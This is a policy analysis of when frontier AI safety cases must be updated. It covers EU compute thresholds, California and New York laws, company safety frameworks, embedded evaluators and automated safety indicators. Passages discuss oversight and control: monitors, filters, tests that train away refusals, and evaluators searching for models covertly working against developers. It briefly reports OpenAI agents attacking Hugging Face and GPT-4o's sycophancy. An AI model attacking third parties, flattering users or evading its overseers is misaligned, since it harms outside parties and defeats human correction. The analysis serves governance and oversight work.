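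If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because users discover a serious fault in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. Six months is a long time because the developer may replace its own model before then.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address who is responsible after someone modifies a model. They treat everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life, so the provider's fine-tuning doesn't create a new model, however extensive it is. The provider's duties to assess risks and keep documents up to date continue throughout that life, so it can't avoid them by calling a release an update.

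A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

Take an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations:

threshold = (3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

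A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. If this model had 300 billion weights (an illustrative figure), the modifier would have to train it on more than about 5.6 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. Very few companies could afford that. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and called the threshold primarily forward-looking.

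A fallback threshold applies when a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a third of the ordinary threshold for the example model, so a company that fine-tuned that model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would become a provider if it could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, but not if it knew the figure. For other general-purpose models, the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

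When the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a modified model that crosses the threshold has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Otherwise, the modifier's documentation need only cover the modification and the data used for it.

The Commission argues that a change this large probably alters a model significantly and that the original provider could not reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk. It also wanted a test that companies could apply easily. The rule is a defensible way to decide who must do the paperwork, but a very poor way to detect dangerous changes. The fine-tunes on insecure code described earlier would have needed more than a million times as much data to reach the threshold. Under the rule, a company that makes a model much more dangerous with a small fine-tune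 does not become its provider. The original provider may have to update its Model Report if it learns of the change, but it may never learn of it if it has published the weights.

The guidelines leave some room to depart from the one-third threshold. It is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission says a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is also unclear who counts as having modified a model when customers fine-tune it through the developer's own online service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, and the developer usually still has the weights.

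### When the Commission does accept something

The European Commission makes one decision that somewhat resembles offshore acceptance. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model nevertheless lacks capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply, but the provider must notify the Commission again if there is a "substantial change in any of the facts" behind the decision. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

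These rules contain the main elements of the offshore system: a baseline, a formal acceptance, and a duty to return to the regulator when the baseline changes. But the Commission decides only whether the model is outside the systemic-risk class, not whether it is safe enough, and the provider cannot base its argument on safeguards. The most dangerous models are therefore the least likely to go through this procedure.

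### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so the example model, at 3 × 10²⁵, would be subject to the EU's duties but not California's.

California requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they deploy "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any involvement of outside evaluators. The report is due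 at or before release, so the state has no time to consider it first.

The law does not say how much modification is substantial. Large developers must publish a framework explaining their approach, including the criteria that trigger updates and disclosures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). They then apply those criteria to their own releases, much as American nuclear plants screen their own modifications under 10 CFR 50.59. Unlike the plants, which use eight criteria written by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, California's developers can choose their own.

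The duty still has some force because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties if it does not. If a framework defined any fourfold increase in compute as a substantial modification, an outsider could point to a release that broke the rule, but a breach would be almost impossible to prove if the company had promised only to consider all relevant factors. A smaller frontier developer must publish transparency reports but doesn't need a framework, so it may have no written criterion for what counts as a substantial modification.

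Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). It seems a developer could raise its threshold for what counts as a "substantial" modification, release an updated model the next day without a report, and justify the new threshold a few weeks later. Drafters could prevent this by making looser criteria take effect only after publication.

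New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version, closer to California's SB 53, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as closely tracking SB 53. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same compute threshold and transparency report trigger as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* quotes a similar duty to explain when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

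Companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law therefore does not cover a company that builds a powerful scaffold around someone else's model, even if the scaffold adds more ability than a new checkpoint would.

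One advantage of New York's RAISE Act is that it gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to set a common meaning for "substantially modified". California's Department of Technology reviews the main definitions in that state's law every year but can only recommend changes, the National Law Review reported.

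### Annual audits

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The state Assembly committee that analysed the draft said the delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law omits this requirement. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

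An audit does not delay a release, and it may come months after the change that most needed checking. It could still address the main weakness of the Californian system if auditors sampled changes the developer had judged insubstantial as well as those it reported. The developer would need to have recorded its reasons for those judgments at the time, which the American nuclear rule did not require San Onofre to do for changes it screened out.

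### Numerical triggers in company frameworks

Before these laws existed, several developers published voluntary frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.) A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger protection. The promise means little unless the developer tests often enough to notice that a model has reached the threshold, so the early frameworks also stated when to test:

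| Developer | Early trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | A fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods (2024), then regular Risk Reports (2026) |
| OpenAI | A more than twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A new or changed deployment that might reach a capability threshold without adequate existing safeguards (2025) |
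| Google DeepMind | An aim of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests, with no fixed multiple (2025) |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. If a new technique lets a developer reach the same performance with half the compute, using it with the original amount of compute doubles the effective compute. For a model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the next test would have been due at about 6 × 10²⁵ under OpenAI's first framework, 1.2 × 10²⁶ under Anthropic's and 1.8 × 10²⁶ under Google DeepMind's.

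The multiples were easy to understand but did not capture gains from better scaffolds or longer reasoning, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits. When Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, it said it was counting calendar time because it could not precisely estimate the effect of such improvements.

### Why the companies loosened them

Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024 because it had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones and left them less time to improve their methods. This is plausible, since good tests of dangerous abilities can take weeks. But a developer could release several models in six months. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score after that revision, arguing that the new policy was less precise than the old one.

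Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a more fundamental change. Anthropic said it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the threats they pose and its safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. These reports are closer to periodic safety reviews than the old evaluations were, because they consider the whole system together. Semafor reported that the same version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's chief science officer told Time that the company would help nobody by stopping on its own while its competitors continued.

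Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that giving up firm thresholds could allow danger to grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. A regular report can catch such cumulative change only if the company compares its models with a fixed earlier baseline, not just with those in the previous report.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework replaced the twofold compute rule with a list of triggers. The list covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the frontier (including some used only inside the company), and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. It also covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. This last trigger improves on the old rule because a compute threshold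 would not detect changes in deployment. OpenAI said it had built more automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes. Testers use such versions to estimate what an attacker could get from a model by training away its refusals. The new triggers also use words such as "significant" and "unexpected". An internal group of experts advises on them, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

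Google DeepMind dropped the fixed multiples but kept capability thresholds. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework has provided for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches one of these thresholds. The framework also extends these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company conducts the reviews itself.

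The developers are right that compute and calendar intervals are poor measures of risk, but an outsider can check whether a company tested a model after six months more easily than whether it exercised good judgement. A developer could combine the two kinds of trigger by promising to test after a fixed period or a fixed increase in compute, and using its judgement only to test sooner.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

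In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs could continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and developers use it to improve models' performance on long tasks.

This proposal would put the trigger much earlier than the American laws do. Under SB 53, a developer can finish training a model and use it internally before any transparency report is due. Requiring a safety case during training could prevent harm from a model that nobody outside the company has used. The EU Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development but does not generally require a completed Model Report until the model goes on the market.

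The proposal also resembles the hold points in British nuclear regulation, except that there the regulator can control whether work continues past them. If OpenAI's own managers accepted the safety case, preparing it would still be useful discipline for the company, but nobody independent would have checked it. A long training run also changes the model continuously, so the safety case would have to predict the abilities of later checkpoints or specify when the next checkpoint must be tested.

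### Releases that companies treated as exempt

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its major models. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, an OpenAI model already in use.

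That is a reasonable argument for less testing, but not for publishing no report. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the model it was meant to replace, and outsiders could not check whether the improvement mattered for safety. Critics including Adler said that system cards were the AI industry's main way of telling the public about safety tests. Under the EU Code, OpenAI could have made a similar argument by presenting GPT-4.1 as similarly safe to o3, but it would have had to justify the comparison in a Model Report. In California, OpenAI's obligations would have depended on how much compute the model had used, which the company has not disclosed.

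In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available without a model card, explaining that the release was "experimental". It published a short card a few weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking international AI safety commitments it had made in 2024. Google said it was meeting them.

Labeling a release experimental would help a company less under EU law, where first supplying a model in the course of business, including through an online interface, counts as placing it on the market. California's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could try to argue that this exception covers an experimental release. The argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

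In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards required by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had classified the model as having "High" cyber capability, which the group said triggered a requirement for extra safeguards against the model acting on its own harmful aims. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only when a model with high cyber capability could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

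When GPT-4.1 was released, such frameworks were voluntary, so critics could only object. When GPT-5.3-Codex was released, a California law required OpenAI to follow its framework, so the meaning of one phrase in it could be a legal question. This legal duty gives companies a reason to write their frameworks more clearly, but also to promise less in them.

### The triggers compared

"Outside approval" in this table means a decision by someone outside the company that must come before the change or release.

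| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides whether it applies | Deadline | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | Justification materially undermined | Developer | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise a reasonable time | No |
| EU Code, periodic update | Six months since the last report, for the most capable models | Fixed date, but the developer applies the exceptions | Every six months | No |
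| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original training compute | Modifier first, then the Commission | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will be met | No |
| EU decision that a model lacks systemic risk | Substantial change in the facts behind the decision | Provider first, then the Commission | None given in the guidelines | The Commission can reverse its decision |
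| California SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Developer | Before or at release | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Developer, possibly under future state rules | Before or at release | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Fixed date | Not a matter of judgement | Annual audits from 2028 | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Fixed interval | Anthropic | Every three to six months | No |
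| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | New frontier model, unexpected gain in ability or significant change in deployment | OpenAI | Before deployment | No |
| OpenAI's September 2026 proposal | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Depends on the final rule | Before the run continues | Depends on who accepts the safety case |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Model reaches a capability threshold | Google DeepMind | Before external launch | No |

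## Keeping a safety case current when models change every few weeks

Offshore and nuclear regulators assess structures that stand for decades, so a review lasting a few months matters little. An AI developer may replace a model before such a review ends. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. If each model had needed a regulator's acceptance of its safety case, and each review had taken a few months, the regulator would usually have been reviewing several cases at once.

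### How many cases would be open

The gaps between these releases were 45, 39, 21 and 6 days, so the mean gap was:

(45 + 39 + 21 + 6) ÷ 4 = 27.75 days

The average number of cases under assessment equals the time each assessment takes divided by the mean gap between submissions, here 27.75 days. If an assessment takes three months, the minimum notice for a material change offshore in Britain, the regulator has about 3.2 cases open on average (90 ÷ 27.75). If it takes 30 days, the Australian offshore regulator's target for a revised case, the average falls to 1.1.

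The averages don't show that cases would sometimes have bunched together. If Anthropic had submitted each case on the day it released the model, the regulator would have had three cases open on 28 September under the 30-day limit and four under the three-month limit. With three-month assessments, Fable 5 would have been accepted on 9 September, eight days after its successor was ready.

Five releases are too few to establish a rate, and they belong to several product lines. Fable went 84 days between versions and Opus 60, so a regulator that assessed each line separately would have faced a slower sequence, though still with less than three months between versions. The calculation also leaves out anything unreleased. A single training run can produce many checkpoints, and staff may use new models long before customers do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed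 up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

Outside reviews already lag behind model releases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By the time it came out, Anthropic had released at least four more models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

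Published estimates also age quickly. The system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 estimated that the company was improving its models at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. About six weeks later, the Haiku 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so they don't prove that the pace rose in those weeks. They do show that a safety case based only on released models can already be out of date when it is published.

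### Safety cases that software helps to update

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for the most capable models but left open when and how developers should update them after deployment. Later that year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system to partly automate these updates in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They borrowed two ideas from the self-driving car industry. The first is the checkable safety argument, which software can compare with the current state of the system it covers. The second is the safety performance indicator, a measurement attached to a claim, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer has support.

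For example, a safety case might claim that a chatbot's filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. The indicator for that claim could be the share of harmful requests the filter blocks in a daily automatic test. If the share drops to 97%, the software flags the claim and every other claim that depends on it. The developer then learns within a day that part of its safety case has failed, when a scheduled review might have found the problem months later.

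The same links help when an engineer changes a component. Each claim lists the versions of the components it relies on, so the software can find the claims that a new version affects and rerun their tests. Claims that pass get a new version number and date. People have to decide what to do about claims that fail or that no automatic test can settle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a reusable pattern in which the developer also compares each new version with the previous one. The paper proposed a registry of validated safety cases in which auditors could trace the changes.

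As Lee and colleagues noted, a company that builds its product on another developer's model can't freeze the configuration it assessed. It at least needs to know when the model has changed, and outsiders often do too. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for checking this, such as whether anyone can match the deployed model to a published safety evaluation and whether the developer repeats the evaluation after an update.

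A safety case should also state its limits. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends specifying the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds beyond which the case stops applying, and warns that even a good case otherwise "degrades silently".

Some changes may need very little new evidence. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) covers AI systems for statistical analysis that their developers keep modifying, and sorts the changes into six kinds. If they meet set conditions, five of these kinds can inherit the validity of an analysis that has already passed its tests. Any other change needs fresh validation. For instance, an extra check that can only veto a positive finding needs no new evidence, because it cannot create a false positive.

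For a chatbot, a similar change would be adding a filter that can only refuse requests. If the developer puts it in front of the old filter, the system cannot let through anything the old filter would have blocked. That is not guaranteed if the new filter replaces the old one. Most changes to a general-purpose model are harder to classify because nobody can prove from a new checkpoint's definition what it will do.

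### One new checkpoint in a small argument

This example, which no developer has adopted, shows how a change spreads through a safety case. The top claim is that a chatbot cannot give an unskilled person serious help with a cyberattack, and four other claims support it. The developer replaces checkpoint A with checkpoint B and changes nothing else.

| Supporting claim | Existing evidence | After the change |
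|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a serious attack, even without the filter | Checkpoint A failed all 40 attempts at a set of attack tasks | The developer can reuse the tasks and scoring method, but must run them on B |
| The filter blocks 99% of harmful requests | A test of the filter on unseen requests | Survives, because this filter reads requests before the model does |
| Every request passes through the filter | An inspection of the server software | Survives if an automatic comparison finds the same software |
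| The model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it receives | A refusal test on checkpoint A | Does not survive, because B may refuse less often |

The first row follows *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026). Developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, but they need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs when the model changes materially. The last row draws on *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A developer who claims that a successor model has a protection must show that the successor inherited it and uses it, and then test the protection again.

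Suppose B refuses as often as A did but succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts at the attack tasks. The first claim is now false, and the software also flags the top claim. The other three claims are still true, but they may no longer be enough to support the top claim. If people send 10,000 harmful requests a month, the filter lets 100 through and the model answers about five of them. B might give those five people serious help, which A could not have done.

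People, rather than the software, have to decide whether five such answers a month are acceptable. They need to reconsider the 99% limit because the developer set it for a model that could not carry out an attack. Five may also be an underestimate, because misleading wording that gets past the filter may be more likely than average to get such an answer from the model.

If the developer had replaced the filter and kept checkpoint A, most of the work would have been rerunning the filter test, which takes little effort. A well-organised safety case therefore saves the most work when a narrow component changes. A new checkpoint affects so many claims that the developer has to repeat most of the resource-intensive tests.

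### Arguing that a new model is no worse

A developer can avoid some of that work by arguing that the new model is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers make this argument for "similarly safe" models. The argument suits a cheaper model released after a flagship. If the tests had supported it, for example, Sonnet 5.5 might have qualified by comparison with Opus 5.5, a more expensive model released six days earlier. A new flagship is a poor candidate because developers usually release one for its greater capabilities.

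For the argument to hold, several things have to be true:

- The earlier model had a full assessment whose conclusions are still sound.
- Both models took the same tests, with the strongest scaffold and the largest budget that an attacker might use.
- The tests were hard enough that the earlier model did not score near the top, and large enough to detect a difference that matters.
- The new model has the same uses, users and safeguards, and tests show that the safeguards still work with it.
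- The developer compared it with the fully assessed model, not just with its immediate predecessor, so that small increases cannot add up unnoticed.

METR's review in November shows how the first condition can fail. If the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, a later model could be "no more capable" than they were and still be over it, so an accurate comparison would lead to the wrong conclusion.

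Another risk is that evaluators test a different version of the model from the one released. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Early access gives outside evaluators more time, but the developer still has to show that the version it releases is no less safe than the one they tested.

A developer may not have time to establish any of this before the next release. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that rapid turnover may make a proposed use impractical, but it does not make evidence about an earlier model apply to a later one by default.

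### Reading reports or working inside the company

Outsiders have mostly reviewed AI safety evidence by reading what the developer gives them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For an earlier review of a pilot report, METR also received written answers and interviewed key staff.

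Pre-release tests have to fit the developer's timetable. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment. Even this limited evaluation took half the mean time between Anthropic's releases.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that evaluators there would have "employee-like access" too. This resembles the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at American nuclear plants. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and see a change before the developer writes a report on it.

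Negotiating the terms took weeks. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators start with more limited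 arrangements; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for narrower pilots. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

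Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

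In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the largest gap for anyone checking whether a safety case is still valid. In a further assessment in early 2027, Transluce and OpenAI intend to look at how test results affect release decisions.

The best evidence that access helps comes from work that began before the pledges. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks, until late October. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. METR could hardly have discovered this from the public report alone.

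However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as the public has to trust a regulator that assesses a confidential safety case, although METR cannot reject a safety case or stop a release.

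### The price of constant checking

Anthropic compared its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admitted the analogy is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that large banks get teams of examiners and have decades of established process, whereas six people with employee-level access would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the material.

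Simple arithmetic supports Krell. A gap of 28 days contains about 20 working days, so six people have about 120 person-days for each release. In that time they must read internal reports, design and run tests, write up the results, negotiate redactions, and follow the models that Anthropic has not released.

More evaluators would cost more money, and who provides it affects their independence. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for all its work. It does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. Anthropic will pay Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, directly for its evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture already have a commercial partnership, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.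 In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with months of internal data from several developers would be a more attractive target.

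Automation can reduce the work of keeping a safety case current, but indicators cover only the hazards somebody thought to measure. A dynamic safety case linked to the tests that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy would have shown no problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

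Frequent alarms can be a problem too. If a safety case has 50 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of failing a new version by bad luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one will raise a false alarm at any given release. With 13 releases a year, staff would investigate more than 30 false alarms and might start dismissing them. Looser limits would reduce the false alarms, but the developer would miss more real faults.

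This is why a dynamic safety case still needs people who look for problems without a checklist. METR's work at OpenAI is supposed to look for misaligned behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Monitoring after release does not replace this search, because it finds a fault only once users are exposed to it.

### Releasing less often

Another reply to the objection from speed is to accept rougher safety cases and improve them quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, argued that companies should publish early versions of their risk practices and revise them often, much as they develop products. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This makes sense for a company-wide policy that everyone knows is provisional, but it is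 riskier for a safety case that justifies releasing a particular model, because an error in the first draft may do harm before the second is ready.

The alternative is to release models less often, to match the pace of assessment. Offshore operators routinely do this when they plan a new compressor around the regulator's notice period. If Anthropic had released one model every 90 days, a three-month assessment would have left an average of one case open instead of three, and evaluators would have had three times as long for each model.

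Longer gaps between releases would make customers wait for useful improvements. A developer might also combine many changes into each release, which makes the cause of a fault harder to find. If every update had to wait, repairs to a broken safeguard would be delayed too. A slower schedule would therefore need a faster route for changes that only add protection, and a check that each change qualifies for it.

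Competition is a harder problem, because a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. In a September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. Those releases did not necessarily contradict him, because he asked for slower progress in capabilities, which does not require fewer releases.

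That difference also limits what a release schedule can achieve. A developer could launch one model a year and still train new ones every month for its own staff. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), some evaluators argue that a review at the end of development misses behaviour that appears during training or internal use. The three models Anthropic finished between July and October were unreleased, but its researchers were already using its most capable internal model in their work. A limit on public releases alone would not have applied to those three models.

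## Drafting triggers and review dates for a frontier model

The rules below are illustrative, and no law or developer has adopted them. They assume a regulator that can accept or reject a safety case for an AI model. The example is again the chatbot whose developer claims that it cannot give an unskilled person serious help with a cyberattack. Most elements come from published proposals or developers' own policies, but the numbers are placeholders that a drafter would have to justify.

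### Recording the baseline

The developer begins by recording the system that the regulator accepted and the claims that rest on each part of it.

| Part | What the developer records | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the checkpoint, and the numerical precision at which it runs | The model fails the attack tasks, refuses 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, and stays within the task the user set |
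| Scaffold | The software version and the complete instructions that reach the model | The same three claims |
| Tools and memory | What each tool can reach, and what the system may store between sessions | The model fails the attack tasks and stays within the task |
| Inference budget | The highest reasoning setting, token limit and number of attempts open to a user | The model fails the attack tasks |
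| Safeguards | The version and threshold of each classifier, and which traffic it reads | The filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and sees all of them |
| Users | Who has access, who may fine-tune, and how many harmful requests arrive each month | About five harmful requests a month get an answer |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. According to *Silent Updates*, the hosting company Replicate identifies models this way, so an evaluator can check later that the model being offered is the one they tested. None of the nine developers in that study gave outsiders a way to make this check. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions. One person scored the developers from public information, although a co-author audited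 the evidence.

The developer should also write down what would make the case fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already commits the company to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. For the chatbot, one such condition could be a success rate above 2% on the attack tasks.

Memory needs its own limit, because a system that keeps notes changes a little with every session. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that, without "a defined runtime state boundary", nobody can measure whether such a system has been substantially modified. The baseline might let the chatbot store a user's preferences for 30 days but never edit its own instructions. Adding notes within that limit would be ordinary operation, while widening the limit would count as a change.

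### Listing the safety-critical controls

The chatbot's list of controls would include the filter, the server software that sends every request through it, the refusal training, the monitoring that suspends abusive accounts, and the security around the weights. The regulator can test whether the list is complete by asking, for each claim, which control's removal would make it false.

Each control needs a minimum level of performance and a time limit for outages, which Australia's offshore rule lacks. OpenAI has set itself a time limit for some of its internal work. When monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

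A similar rule could give the chatbot's developer 30 minutes to restore a broken filter. If the filter was still broken after that, the developer would have to stop the service or send requests to a weaker model with its own accepted case. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests similar routing for risky requests from customers whose identity the developer has not checked.

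### Eight screening questions

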